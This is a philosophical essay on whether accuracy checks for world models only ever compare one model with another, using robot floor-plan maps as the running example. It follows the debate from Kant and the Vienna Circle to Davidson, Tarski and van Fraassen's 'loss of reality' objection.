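# Whether formal correspondence criteria only ever compare one model with another

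## What the objection says

An agent that plans ahead needs some way of predicting its surroundings, and a correspondence criterion is a formal rule for deciding whether its predictions are right. The criterion compares the agent's model with a reference and returns a match, a mismatch or a degree of error. The objection is that the reference is always another description, such as a floor plan, a table of measurements or a set of equations, so a criterion only ever compares one model with another and never compares a model with the world itself.

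Suppose a cleaning robot builds a map of an office from its laser readings. To check the map, an engineer lays it over a surveyor's floor plan and measures the distance between the walls on each. If the average gap is 5 cm, the engineer will naturally report that the robot's map is accurate to 5 cm. But the floor plan is also a map, which a surveyor made with instruments on a particular day. If someone has moved a partition since then, the comparison will count it as an error when the robot's map shows the partition where it now stands.

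The robot's map is the agent's model, M. The floor plan is the reference model, R, which a theorist uses in place of the world when judging M. The office is the target, W, the part of the world that M and R are both about. The engineer computed a relation between M and R, but people want a claim about M and W. To infer that claim from the engineer's result, they need to know how R relates to W, and the engineer trusted the surveyor on that without checking.

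For distances the dependence is exact. Let d be the average distance between paired points on the walls. The triangle inequality then gives

|d(M,R) − d(R,W)| ≤ d(M,W) ≤ d(M,R) + d(R,W)

A score of 5 cm means the robot's true error is between 3 and 7 cm if the plan is off by 2 cm, but between 35 and 45 cm if the plan is off by 40 cm. An objector will add that any figure for the plan's error, d(R,W), will itself have come from another survey.

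Engineers meet this problem in practice. *Tightly Coupled SLAM with Imprecise Architectural Plans* (2024) describes tests at five construction sites, where a legged robot gathered the data for 3D maps and the researchers scored the maps by their error against the architectural plans. (In SLAM, or simultaneous localization and mapping, a robot builds a map while working out its own position on it.) The plans were imprecise, but nobody had measured how far the real walls departed from them, so the researchers shifted walls in the plans to create deviations of a known size. This told them the gap between two versions of R, but not the gap between R and W. *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (2019) points out that floor plans are sometimes missing or out of date, while many robots can readily redraw their maps as a building changes. M may then be closer to W than R is, and a score against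 R counts M's correct departures from R as errors.

### Some terms

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict how its surroundings behave, including how they respond to its actions. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly describes the field as the study of how an environment evolves and how outside actions change it. The robot's map alone barely qualifies, but it becomes part of a world model once the robot uses it to predict that moving another two metres forward will bring it to a wall.

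In mathematics, a mapping is a function that pairs the states or variables of one system with those of another, such as the cells of a robot's grid with patches of floor. Most formal criteria require a mapping that preserves some structure. The strictest requirement is isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing under which every relation on one side holds on the other. *World model*, a reference page from agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), rejects isomorphism as a definition because an agent usually cannot hold a perfect copy of the world around it. It also describes homomorphism, which lets many states of the world share one state of the model, as usually too strict. It calls for an error parameter, such as a number ε > 0, because something can still be a model if it is somewhat wrong.

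A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how each one depends on others. It is used to predict the effects of interventions, which set a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that recommends a treatment D for a disease Y, which is also influenced by blood pressure Z. Some patients take a second drug that holds Z at 1. For them, "Z = 1" replaces the equation that normally determines Z. This differs from selecting patients whose blood pressure happens to be 1, because their blood pressure still depends on its usual causes.

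A generator is the program or random process that produces everything that happens in a synthetic environment. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) audits agents' predictions in one such environment, a text game of household tasks called ALFWorld. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action, and the game's program returns the next observation. A judge then receives both texts, with instructions to ignore differences in wording and decide whether the prediction captures what the action did to the state of the world. The instructions label the program's text "ground truth". Whether the program counts as R or as W in such a case is disputed.

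### What hangs on an accuracy claim

Researchers already report the accuracy of world models as a number. *Dyna-Think* (2025), which studies AI agents that learn to simulate the results of their actions, gives a "World Model Accuracy" for each agent and reports that one training method raised it by 16.8 percentage points. Average accuracy on a task also correlates with success on that task, at 0.32 or higher for every model tested. The paper calls this correlation strong, although a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variance.

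Such a figure matters because people want to use the model in place of the world. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) explains that trial and error with real robots is risky and expensive, so agents practise inside a world model, M, and apply what they learn to tasks in the real world, W. *AI and World Models* (2026) summarises a more ambitious use proposed by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. His "Scientist AI" would form theories about the world and, without acting itself, estimate the effects of actions that another AI recommends, so that it serves as a guardrail. If engineers had certified its world model against a faulty reference, the guardrail could underestimate the risk of a harmful action and let it through.

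How much error people can tolerate depends on the use. *Comparison of Varied 2D Mapping Approaches by Using Practice-Oriented Evaluation Criteria* (2022) found an average deviation of 55.59 cm in a map derived from OpenStreetMap building outlines. That error is small enough for finding the right building, but slightly larger than the width of the transport robot in the same tests. In the medical case, the AI may be right about the treatment's effect on the patients it trained on and wrong about its effect on those whose blood pressure a second drug controls, so anyone who calls it accurate needs to say under which interventions.

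### The argument from mediated access

*Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth*, an essay that a user called pragmatist posted on the forum LessWrong in 2015, states the objection clearly. The correspondence theory is the view that a belief or model is true when it matches the world. The writer distinguishes two ways of evaluating a model, by how useful it is for one's goals and by how well it represents its domain, and asks how anyone could do the second.

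1. To test whether a model represents its domain, one has to pair parts of the model with parts of the world (the essay's example is a symbol that stands for the mass of the Sun) and then check that the relations among the parts agree.
2. Pairing two things takes access to both.
3. Nobody has access to the world except through models. People build some of these deliberately, such as quantum field theory, and the brain builds others unconsciously, such as the visual cortex's model of one's immediate surroundings.
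4. So in any actual comparison the second term is a model as well. It passes for reality because nobody in that context disputes it. The essay's word for such a model is "transparent".
5. The correspondence theory says that truth relates a model to the world itself and not to a second model. No comparison ever delivers that relation, and to describe correspondence in such terms is a "category error".

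Step 4 is the most original part. R is a role, and an object that plays it in one comparison may not play it in another. When someone says that a drawing shows a scar on the left of a man's face while in reality the scar is on the right, "reality" means what the speaker sees. When a psychologist says that people see two colours as the same although in reality they differ, what people see is now being checked, and "reality" means the readings of instruments that measure how surfaces reflect light. Those instruments rest on theories of optics. Similarly, the floor plan plays R when the engineer scores the robot, but it plays M when a building inspector checks the plan with a laser scanner.

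Readers of the essay questioned steps 3 and 5. One commenter asked what "direct access" could mean, since looking at a tree seems to count as access because information passes from the tree to the brain much as it passes from a hard drive to a processor. If access through a model is still access, step 4 is much weaker. Another argued that a chain from the world to a first model and then to a second may limit the second model's accuracy but does not stop it from matching the world. The same holds for floor plans by the triangle inequality, if W can be written into the formula at all. The objection to step 5 was that it shifts from how people verify a match to what a match is.

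The essay's author is not satisfied with the idea that truth is agreement among models, because someone hallucinating in a void could have models that agree perfectly. The author also rejects the reply that causal links tie models to the world, and concludes that only usefulness deserves to be called truth.

### Bateson's maps of maps

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson gave an older version of the objection in *Form, Substance, and Difference* (1970), a lecture in memory of Alfred Korzybski, who made "the map is not the territory" famous. Bateson argued that "the territory never gets in at all". On his account, a mapmaker observes the land by eye or with a measuring stick, makes representations, and puts them on paper. The paper map represents what was in the mapmaker's retinal representation, and asking what that representation is based on leads to another map, without end.

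The 2015 essay is about checking a finished map, whereas Bateson's regress is about how anyone gets a map in the first place, so the regress applies directly to R. For example, a floor plan is drawn from a surveyor's notebook, the notebook records a rangefinder reading, and the reading comes from a pulse of light reflected off a wall.

Other parts of the lecture are less bleak. Bateson held that differences, such as those in altitude, vegetation or surface, do get from the territory onto the map. A perfectly uniform territory would leave only its boundaries on the map. He also restated the regress in a footnote that reads more mildly. At each step, he wrote, whatever carries the difference before the step is a "territory", and whatever carries it after the step is a "map" of that territory. Read this way, the wall is the territory of the returning light pulse, and the map-territory relation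 holds at every link of the chain, including the one that starts at the wall. There is no such link in the main text, because the territory there is a thing in itself that nobody can do anything with.

### Three readings

"Tests only compare models with models" can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The checking claim, which concerns people and their instruments, is that nobody can verify a match except against another representation. One could refute it by producing a check against something that isn't a representation. A robot bumping into a wall is the obvious candidate, though an objector will reply that the bump sensor's signal is one more piece of data. One could also grant that every check uses a representation but deny that the representation is therefore what one checks against. Someone who reads a thermometer, for example, seems to have found out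 about the temperature of the room and not just about the thermometer. Marian David (2016) argues this way about thoughts and their objects in *Anti-Realism*.

The definition claim is about mathematics, and it would hold even for an observer who could see everything. A formal criterion relates formal objects, so the world itself cannot be one of the things it relates. Recent papers illustrate this. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) defines the "true world" as a tuple, W⋆ = (𝒜, 𝒴, ℋ, Pr⋆), whose entries include a finite set of actions and a rule Pr⋆ for the probabilities of outcomes. A world model is exact only if its probabilities reproduce those of Pr⋆. Although the paper labels the tuple W⋆, a tuple is a description, so it belongs under R in the scheme of M, R and W. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* likewise uses one structural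 causal model for the AI and another to describe the real world, and its "grounding" condition relates the two.

To refute the definition claim, someone could state a criterion with a physical system as one of its terms, such as a causal relation between a wall and a cell in the robot's memory. Or they could argue that the symbols in the reference place refer to physical things. When a physicist writes m for the mass of the Sun, the letter refers to a mass, not to another letter. If Pr⋆ refers in the same way to how often things actually happen, then one side of a formula about tuples can refer to the world. The 2015 essay denies this, arguing that letting a symbol stand for the Sun's mass only connects a mathematical model to a verbal one.

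The truth claim is that accuracy is therefore nothing more than agreement among models. Neither the checking claim nor the definition claim supports that inference. On checking, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* notes that a proposition does not fail to correspond to reality just because we cannot know that it corresponds. One of the essay's commenters gave the example of two things existing exactly 100,000 years apart, which is hard or impossible to verify, but its meaning is clear. On definition, an examiner's marking scheme compares a pupil's answer with an answer key and not with the event itself, yet nobody infers that the key's date is what makes it true that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066.

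Even together, the checking claim and the definition claim do not establish the truth claim. Suppose every wall on the robot's map is where it should be, the only formal score uses an outdated plan, and nobody can check the map except by commissioning another survey. Both claims hold in this case, and the map is still accurate. A defender of the truth claim will say that it makes no sense to call the map accurate here, but needs a further premise to show this. The encyclopedia entry sets out the premise that a statement's truth conditions are the conditions under which speakers make a practice of asserting it, and that the only conditions they can recognise as justifying it are those under which it fits their other beliefs. Applied to the office, this means that the conditions under which the map is accurate are just those that entitle engineers to call it accurate, and that only agreement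 with other surveys ever entitles them to do so.

A counterexample would need models that all agree and are all wrong. Three plans copied from one mistaken drawing are not enough, because measuring with a tape would produce a fourth model that disagrees with them. In a real counterexample, no disagreement would ever turn up, and the coherence theorist replies that calling such a case possible assumes the point at issue. An opponent therefore has to attack the premise about assertion by showing that engineers can mean more by "accurate" than the tests they use to decide whether to say it.

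## Can a belief be compared with a fact?

Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, finds the same reasoning in philosophers from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus to Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson in the twentieth century. They disagreed about what to conclude from it. Sextus held that nobody can tell true judgments from false ones, which is the checking claim in a sceptical form. Putnam found that unacceptable and gave up the idea that truth is correspondence, a step towards the truth claim. George Berkeley traced the problem to the assumption that objects exist independently of minds. He thought that if minds help to make objects, people have direct access to them.

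### Kant's unknown witness

Immanuel Kant's *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled on Kant's behalf, gives a short version of the problem. Truth is supposed to be the agreement of a cognition (here, a judgment) with its object. But I can compare the object with my cognition only by cognising it, that is, by forming another judgment about it. The object is outside me and the cognition is in me, so I can decide only whether my cognition of the object agrees with my cognition of the object. The handbook compares this to a man in court who calls a witness nobody knows, who then tries to establish his own credibility by insisting that the man who called him is honest.

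Vanzo points out that the first half of this argument proves little. We do have to cognise an object before comparing a judgment with it, but this is no obstacle, since nobody could compare a judgment with something totally unknown. The witness example supplies the missing reason. To check a judgment p, a person consults other judgments, q and r, which she has formed by looking and listening. Dreams and illusions show that such judgments can be wrong, so she has no stronger reason to believe q and r than to believe p.

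That last step is weak, because q could be wrong and still be much better supported than p. An engineer who has seen a surveyor's figures prove accurate in other buildings has a reason to trust the plan, but she does not yet have a similar reason to trust a new robot. Those earlier successes were also comparisons with measurements, but the argument works only if no measurement is ever better supported than the thing it checks, and the fallibility of the senses does not establish that.

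Kant did not accept the sceptical conclusion either. Vanzo counts at least eleven sentences in his writings and lectures from 1781 onwards that describe truth as the agreement of a cognition with its object, and argues that Kant rejected the premise that comparison is impossible. On this reading, a judgment can serve as a check if it comes from the senses and fits the general laws of experience, such as the law that every change has a cause. This is how people tell waking from dreaming. Agreement among judgments is not enough by itself. Kant regarded Christian Wolff's philosophy as a model of systematic thinking but thought it contained false principles and bad proofs.

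Vanzo argues that this solution depends on Kant's transcendental idealism, roughly the view that objects in space and time are appearances that the mind's own forms help shape. An engineer who thinks the position of the walls doesn't depend on what minds are like cannot adopt the whole solution, but she can still adopt its requirement that a check include some input from the senses.

### The guidebook and the cathedral

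The argument returned in the 1930s in the Vienna Circle. In the first of his papers in Jeffrey, *Selected Philosophical Essays*, Carl Hempel recounts how the Circle began with a correspondence theory taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein, on which a statement is true if the state of affairs it expresses exists. Otto Neurath was the first to object, arguing that people compare statements with other statements and never with "reality". Rudolf Carnap took up some of Neurath's main theses, and Hempel defended the resulting view in 1935 as a "restrained coherence theory".

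Observation still had a place in this theory as "protocol sentences", which are observers' reports. Jeffrey pictures Neurath's version as a bin into which scientists drop their reports on slips of paper, with the bin's contents at any time being the empirical basis of science at that time.

Moritz Schlick answered with the example of a sentence in his Baedeker guidebook about the number of spires on a certain cathedral. He could compare the sentence with the cathedral by looking. His opponents allegedly found a "detestable metaphysics" in this, according to *Hidden Agendas Knowledge and Verification*.

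Hempel wrote a rejoinder in the same year. On the view he defended, looking bears on the guidebook only through the report it leads the visitor to accept. When Schlick looks up, he accepts "I see two spires" and finds that the guidebook's sentence agrees with it, so he is comparing two sentences. If he later learns that scaffolding hid a third spire, he will withdraw his report, as he might withdraw any other statement.

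Hempel's side is right that the check ends with a comparison of sentences, but this description leaves out the observation that comes first. Suppose one visitor checks the guidebook against a second guidebook, while another walks to the square and counts the cathedral's spires. Both end up comparing two sentences, but if a spire had collapsed overnight, only the sentence from the visitor who counted would have been different. At a congress in Paris in 1935, Carnap said that confirming a statement takes two operations, formulating an observation and confronting statements with each other, and he warned against losing sight of the first. The checking claim is true of the second operation, but the first is not a comparison, and it is where the cathedral affects the result.

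Bertrand Russell ridiculed the theory for the same omission. If a fact is whatever is consistent with the propositions a community already accepts, he wrote in 1940, then "empirical truth can be determined by the police". This is unfair to a theory that keeps Carnap's first operation, because the police cannot decide what the next visitor to the square will see, even if they confiscate the slips in the bin. According to Jeffrey, Neurath and Hempel did give observation a large role but muddled it by confusing truth with confirmation; Hempel still found it excruciating to recall these papers in 1955.

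### Causes and reasons

Davidson's *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) challenges the first operation. Davidson grants that the cathedral causes the visitor's belief, but he denies that a cause is a reason. A reason has to stand in a logical relation to what it supports, by entailing it or making it more probable, and only something that can be true or false can do that. A sensation can't be true or false, so only another belief can count as a reason for holding a belief. In the office, the tape's contact with the wall explains why the surveyor believes that the partition is 4.20 m from the window, but her belief is justified by a further belief that she read a sound tape correctly.

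Davidson still held that beliefs are connected to the world. He argued that an interpreter can work out what people believe only by finding what in their shared surroundings regularly causes their beliefs, so most beliefs about plain matters have to be true. Even if he is right, his argument is about beliefs taken together, while an engineer wants to know about one particular partition.

Volpe, in *Realism and the Epistemic Accessibility of Correspondence Truth*, gives a realist answer that suits single cases better. On his account, having access to reality means having true representations because one can tell truth from falsehood among the relevant alternatives. It does not require stepping outside one's representations to compare them with reality. The surveyor has such access if she would have written down a different figure had the partition stood at 3.90 m or 4.50 m. It need not matter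 whether she can also cite a belief as evidence of this ability.

The dispute is then over whether knowing something requires being able to say why one's method is reliable. Volpe thinks it generally does not. But when an engineer signs off a map, other people usually ask her for a reason, and she will give them something like a calibration certificate for the tape, which is another representation. The checking claim therefore seems right about the reasons people can cite, but doubtful about what they can find out. Volpe does not claim to refute a radical sceptic, who would question whether the surveyor has the ability at all.

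### Truth and the test of truth

Carnap drew a second distinction in Paris, between defining truth and giving a criterion of confirmation. The main realist reply to the comparison argument is based on this distinction. William Alston made it central to his defence of realism in *A Realist Conception of Truth* (1996). On his view, a statement is true if things are as it states them to be, regardless of anyone's evidence. The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* also makes no reference to an observer. On that definition, x is true if and only if x corresponds to some fact.

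A defender of the truth claim will fall back on the premise that a map is accurate if and only if engineers are entitled to call it accurate. Carnap had an argument that bears on this premise. Ordinary speakers accept that for any statement, either it or its negation is true, but for the vast majority of statements, nobody has confirmed either. If "true" meant "confirmed", people would therefore have to abandon the law of excluded middle.

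Suppose the robot's map marks a cavity behind a wall that nobody has opened. Before anyone drills, engineers will say that the map is either right or wrong about the cavity, so they evidently mean more by "right" than that the map has passed a test. Someone can respond by giving up excluded middle, as some logicians have, but that changes how people use the word, which the premise was supposed to describe.

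Volpe attacks the motive for replacing correspondence. People give it up because it seems to put truth out of reach, so the replacement should make truth easier to check. Suppose a map is "accurate" if every survey would agree with it in the long run. Nobody has those surveys, so accuracy in this sense is no easier to check than before. Volpe argues that every theory that defines truth by evidence has this problem unless it adopts strict verificationism, which holds that people could verify every truth. Defining accuracy by the surveys already on file would make it possible to check, but then a map could become less accurate because a survey was lost.

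Another worry is that people invent their categories, which therefore cannot match the world as it is. Philips, in *Mirroring without Metaphysics*, responds with two invented categories. "Fleugels" are animals that weigh more than three pounds and can fly, and "fleegals" are all other animals. Nobody would say that this classification reflects the deep structure of nature, yet there are more fleegals than fleugels, and anyone can check this by counting. Philips also thinks that correspondence is no more mysterious than the relation between a good map and its terrain. That is a fair answer to someone who cannot see what correspondence would be, but it doesn't explain how to find out whether a particular map corresponds to its terrain.

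The same is true of the whole reply, which blocks the step from the checking claim to the truth claim but does not affect the checking claim itself. An engineer who can distinguish accuracy from tests of accuracy still does not know how accurately the plan represents the walls. Douglas McDermid, whom Vanzo cites, complains that understanding truth as correspondence gives inquirers no rules of action. The complaint is a little too strong, because knowing that the tests are about the walls gives the engineer a reason to distrust the plan rather than the robot when she hears that someone has moved a partition.

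### Using the plan and mentioning it

Another reply distinguishes using words from mentioning them. "'Paris' has five letters" mentions a word, while "Paris is in France" uses it to talk about a city. An engineer can likewise mention the plan ("the plan shows the partition 4.20 m from the window") or use it ("the partition is 4.20 m from the window"). The second sentence is about the partition, even if the plan is her only grounds for saying it.

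The logician Alfred Tarski gave a schema that connects the two:

"p" is true if and only if p.

Put a sentence in place of p and the result is, for example, that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The left side mentions a sentence and the right side uses it to talk about snow. With the schema, the engineer can reason from her comparison to the office:

1. The robot's map, M, represents the partition as 4.20 m from the window.
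2. The plan, R, represents it as 4.20 m from the window, so M and R agree.
3. R holds: the partition is 4.20 m from the window.
4. What M represents is true if and only if the partition is 4.20 m from the window.
5. So M is right about the partition.

The formal criterion provides only the agreement in line 2. In line 3 the engineer moves from the plan to a claim about the office, and the conclusion does not mention the plan. The reasoning also allows for errors. Asserting the plan to within 2 cm means saying that each wall stands within 2 cm of where the surveyor drew it, which gives the figure for the plan's error that the triangle inequality needs. W enters the calculation because the engineer is talking about the walls, without anyone having to put the office itself into a formula.

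This is a good answer to the definition claim. Even if a criterion relates only formal objects, a theorist who asserts one of them says something about the world. Bas van Fraassen argues similarly about scientists who fit theories to data.

The schema makes no claim until someone replaces p with a sentence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Correspondence theorists conclude that it cannot be a general theory of truth, while deflationists reply that truth needs no such theory. The engineer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because she needs only one instance of the schema. But the words in that instance must refer to something. Tarski defines the truth of sentences in terms of two simpler relations: names denote objects, and objects satisfy predicates. Some philosophers want a causal account of these relations, while Davidson thought they needed no explanation.

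The issue is more pressing for a floor plan than for an English sentence, because someone has to specify which line stands for which wall. Putnam argued that the structure of a description cannot settle this. The 2015 LessWrong essay likewise denied that assigning symbols to things takes anyone beyond models. Yet its argument uses words to talk about people, brains and the visual cortex. If words never refer to things, the essay has told its readers nothing about anyone's access to the world. Anyone who states the objection therefore relies on the fact that words refer to things, though this does not explain how they do.

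The reply leaves R unquestioned, so it does not answer the checking claim. Comparing M with R does not support line 3, and an engineer with an outdated plan can follow the same five lines to a false conclusion. If she is 90 per cent confident in what the plan shows about the partition, and the map shows the same, she should be at least 90 per cent confident in the map on that point. That confidence comes from her confidence in the plan, which the comparison has not tested.

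Still, she can question the plan tomorrow with a tape measure, though she will then be trusting the tape. Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever putting it into dry dock. They can replace any plank while standing on others. The reply rules out a claim of accuracy from someone who will not assert any reference model. A paper that defines the "true world" as a tuple of actions and probabilities makes no claim about an actual laboratory until someone asserts that a particular tuple describes it.

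### Worley's case against the territory

In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, Gordon Worley (2021) prefers not to assume a territory at all. Worley argues that to judge maps by the territory, people have to presume it exists before they have any criterion of truth, so they cannot have tested that presumption. This metaphysical assumption also adds another chance to be mistaken. Worley instead proposes that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts experience. People have to trust experience anyway, because any grounds for doubting it would also come from experience. They can still infer an external world, as long as their notion of truth does not depend on it.

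Unlike Neurath, Worley does not make other statements the standard. Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that the correspondence theory assumes only that some territory exists, not what it is like. People can revise that assumption, and leaving the success of predictions unexplained does not make a theory more parsimonious. Another argued that people can make good predictions without a good map. If a clock has stopped at ten o'clock, someone who happens to check it at ten still gets the right time.

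The longest exchange was about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A large enough grid can contain a working computer, and so perhaps observers. A commenter imagined an N × N grid, which a list of N² binary digits describes completely at each step. No observer inside the grid could write out the list, but the commenter argued that an observer who believes the list exists, and that its entries always obey the rules, is still correct.

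Worley replied that the commenter could write down the list only from outside the grid, whereas an inhabitant has to infer it from within and could be wrong. The commenter agreed that no inhabitant can have the complete view, but denied that this makes the idea of a complete view nonsense. By the end, Worley accepted that people can infer an objective world with ever greater confidence, and objected mainly to treating that world as a starting point. This is a reasonable position on the order in which people find things out, but it does not support the truth claim, because the inhabitants' belief about the list is right or wrong whether or not they can check it.

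Worley's own criterion is also hard to apply without referring to the territory. Suppose the office has a glass partition that the robot's laser passes through. The robot's map shows open floor there, and the robot correctly predicts that its laser will detect nothing. Judged by the robot's experience so far, the map is true, and it stays true until the robot drives into the glass. An engineer would say that the map was wrong all along. Worley could agree by counting the experiences the robot would have had on routes it never took. But then something has to determine what those experiences would have been, and the obvious candidate is the position of the glass.

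## Scientific models and the data they are fitted to

Philosophers of science have developed the definition claim in the most detail, because many theories are pieces of mathematics and it isn't obvious what scientists compare them with. Suppes (1962), in *Models of Data*, argued that an exact account of how theories relate to data needs a hierarchy of models of different logical types. Mathematicians usually compare two models of the same type, but a scientist testing a theory often can't, because some of the theory's notions have no directly observable counterpart in the data. She instead compares the theory with a data model, a cleaned and organised summary of her measurements.

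### From counted deer to a curve

Van Fraassen's *Representation* (2006) uses the example of the growing deer population of Princeton, New Jersey. To add numbers to his example, suppose a team counts deer every spring in sample plots covering a tenth of the area. The team believes its spotters see four deer out of five, so it multiplies each count by 12.5 to estimate the whole herd.

| Years since start | Deer counted | Estimated herd | Smoothed curve |
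|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 47 | 588 | 600 |
| 2 | 58 | 725 | 720 |
| 3 | 31 (fog) | none | 864 |
| 4 | 83 | 1,038 | 1,037 |
| 5 | 99 | 1,238 | 1,244 |

The team throws out the foggy year and draws a smooth curve, D(t) = 500 × 1.2ᵗ, through the remaining estimates. This curve is the data model. It has a value at every instant, including 946.5 deer after three and a half years, although a real herd always contains a whole number of deer.

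A biologist now proposes a theory. While food is plentiful, each deer has the same chance of giving birth or dying in any year, so the herd grows at a rate proportional to its size:

dN/dt = (b − d)N, and therefore N(t) = N(0)e^((b − d)t)

Here b and d are births and deaths per deer per year. With N(0) = 500 and b − d at about 0.18, the theory's curve coincides with D, so the biologist has found a match between two mathematical functions.

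A theory can fail such a comparison. Van Fraassen also discusses light passing through two narrow slits onto a screen, from a source so weak that spots appear one at a time. Experimenters record the proportion of hits in each small area of the screen, first with both slits open and then with each slit open alone. They smooth these proportions into three probability functions. If each particle of light went through one slit or the other, the function for two open slits would be a mixture of the functions for each slit alone. It isn't, so that theory fails. The smoothing also involves a hypothesis, because later repetitions might fit the smoothed functions badly.

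### The loss of reality

A structure, in this literature, is a set of elements together with some relations among them. A structure-preserving mapping h takes elements of one structure to elements of another so that

if ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ ∈ R, then ⟨h(a₁), …, h(aₙ)⟩ ∈ S,

where R is a relation in the first structure and S is its counterpart in the second. To define h, one first needs a set for a₁ to belong to. A curve is a set of pairs of numbers, but a herd of deer is some animals in a wood. Hans Reichenbach noticed the difficulty in 1920, as van Fraassen recounts. To pair the points of two sets, someone must have defined the points on each side independently, and on the side of reality nobody has.

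A realist will reply that the herd has parts, so the mapping can be defined on the set of deer and relations such as "is the mother of". Van Fraassen answers that one can divide a physical thing into parts in many ways, such as a herd into individual animals, families, or males and females. Anyone who picks one division is already representing the herd as having those parts, so the relation between the herd and its set of parts needs explaining as much as the relation between the herd and the curve. And if people may choose parts and relations freely, a match becomes far too easy to find, as Max Newman proved in 1928.

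This is right about mappings, since the mathematics does not determine whether to use animals or families. But people can choose what to count without deciding what the total will be, as with Philips's fleegals.

Van Fraassen named this problem the "Loss of Reality Objection" in *Scientific Representation* (2008). If the only match is between the theory and the data model, the theory seems to fit someone's description of the deer rather than the deer themselves. *On the pragmatic equivalence between representing data and phenomena* (Nguyen 2016) quotes a blunter version from the philosopher F. A. Muller: "We don't want simulacra. We want the real thing." The objection is especially awkward for van Fraassen, an empiricist who suspends judgment about unobservable things but thinks science aims to be right about observable ones, because theories that represent only graphs are not even about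 deer.

### Van Fraassen's answer

The answer in van Fraassen's paper depends on who is using the curve.

1. Nothing in the curve D makes it a curve about deer. The same exponential could summarise the growth of a colony of bacteria. It represents the herd because someone uses it that way, having decided what to count and how to summarise it.
2. "The theory fits the herd" and "the theory fits the herd as someone represents it" are different claims.
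3. Anyone who checks the theory will compare it with a representation, in this case D.
4. Suppose D is the biologist's own representation of the herd, and she agrees that the theory fits it. If she then doubts that the theory fits the herd, she is in effect saying that the herd has grown in this way, but that for all she knows or believes it is not true that it has.
5. Nobody can coherently assert that. It is like "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining", an example of what philosophers call Moore's paradox. The sentence may be true, since people are often wrong about the weather, but a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as having the belief that the second half denies.
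6. So for her, the two claims in step 2 come to the same thing. Their equivalence is a "pragmatic tautology", which means that it could logically be false but she cannot deny it.

The checking claim is conceded in step 3. The answer to the definition claim is that the mapping does run between mathematical objects, but this does not make the theory a theory about a curve. Van Fraassen's comparison is that someone who asserts that snow is purple has said something false about snow, not something true about purple snow. The engineer did something close to this when she stopped mentioning the floor plan and used it to say where the partition was.

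It is less clear that the answer deals with the worry behind the objection. Moore's paradox arises only for a speaker talking about her own present beliefs. "It is raining and she doesn't believe it" is an ordinary remark, as is "It was raining and I didn't believe it". A critic who has not adopted D can therefore coherently ask whether the theory fits the actual deer. Suppose the spotters actually see only three out of five deer, so that the herd is a third larger every year than D shows. The critic is then right to doubt that the theory fits the deer, even though it matches D exactly and the biologist cannot coherently voice that doubt while she stands by D.

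Van Fraassen does not think the biologist's position implies that her curve must be correct, any more than Moore's paradox implies that people are clairvoyant about the weather. He also says that he has finessed the objection instead of answering it directly, which seems a fair description.

### Using a curve without believing it

Nguyen rebuilds the argument premise by premise, mostly from the 2008 book, and accepts its first half. To get a prediction from a model, a user has to enter the target's present state, such as the size of the herd. She usually takes the size from a data model, and in doing so represents the herd as that size. The argument then needs the further premise that representing the herd as that size commits her to believing that it is.

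Nguyen argues that this premise is false. A caricaturist can draw Margaret Thatcher with horns and a tail, and so represent her as draconian, while having no opinion of her character. He might even be a loyal Conservative who took a commission from the Labour Party because he needed the money, and who praises her as he draws. His behaviour would be odd, but he would contradict himself only if he *asserted* that she was draconian while praising her. The loyal Conservative's case also rules out the weaker premise that representing something in a certain way at least commits a person to not believing the opposite.

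Van Fraassen could also require the user to take the data model to be accurate. Nguyen finds it plausible that this commits her to the belief. But people can use a model without meeting that requirement. A biologist might enter a low fitness value to see what would happen under a council that favours culling. Climate scientists get predictions by running their models on RCP2.6, a scenario with very deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that, according to Nguyen, nobody believes will come about.

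This objection succeeds against the argument as van Fraassen gives it. A defender can reply that the biologist publishes D as a finding, so she asserts it and can't flatly deny that a theory fitting D fits the herd. That is correct, but the conclusion now depends on her assertion, and van Fraassen had tried to get it from her use of D alone. The reply also allows the doubt he wanted to exclude, since scientists usually publish estimates with error bars and can coherently say "our theory fits our best estimate, which may be too low."

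Nguyen also objects that the argument is about accuracy and so assumes that the theory represents the deer in the first place. Van Fraassen's principle that things represent only when people use them to represent explains little about how a use of mathematics comes to be about animals. Nguyen concludes that someone who explains representation by mappings has to find the structures in the world after all, give up the explanation, or accept that theories represent only data. He regards the last option as absurd.

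### True statements about deer

Ghins (2011), in *Models, Truth and Realism*, offers a realist answer. He agrees that only structures can be represented, in the strict sense that requires a mapping, and concludes that scientists do not represent phenomena but make true statements about them. His example is a visible triangle. An observer can arrange the lengths of its sides in order, measure them to get a data model, and fit the result into Euclidean geometry. All of these structures depend on statements such as "this side is 10 cm long". That statement attributes a property to a thing without setting up a mapping, so the question of how a mapping relates to the thing does not arise.

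The statement "there were 40 deer in the plots that spring" is true if there were 40 deer in the plots. It is about animals, and the team built D from statements like it. Ghins develops this point in *Bas van Fraassen on Success and Adequacy in Representing and Modelling* with the example of a systematic measurement error. The mapping between the observed structure and the data model can be correct while the data model is wrong, because the planets, or the deer, do not have the properties attributed to them. The spotters who miss two deer in five make this kind of error. Unlike van Fraassen's answer, this answer explains what the critic is asking and why the biologist's beliefs cannot settle it.

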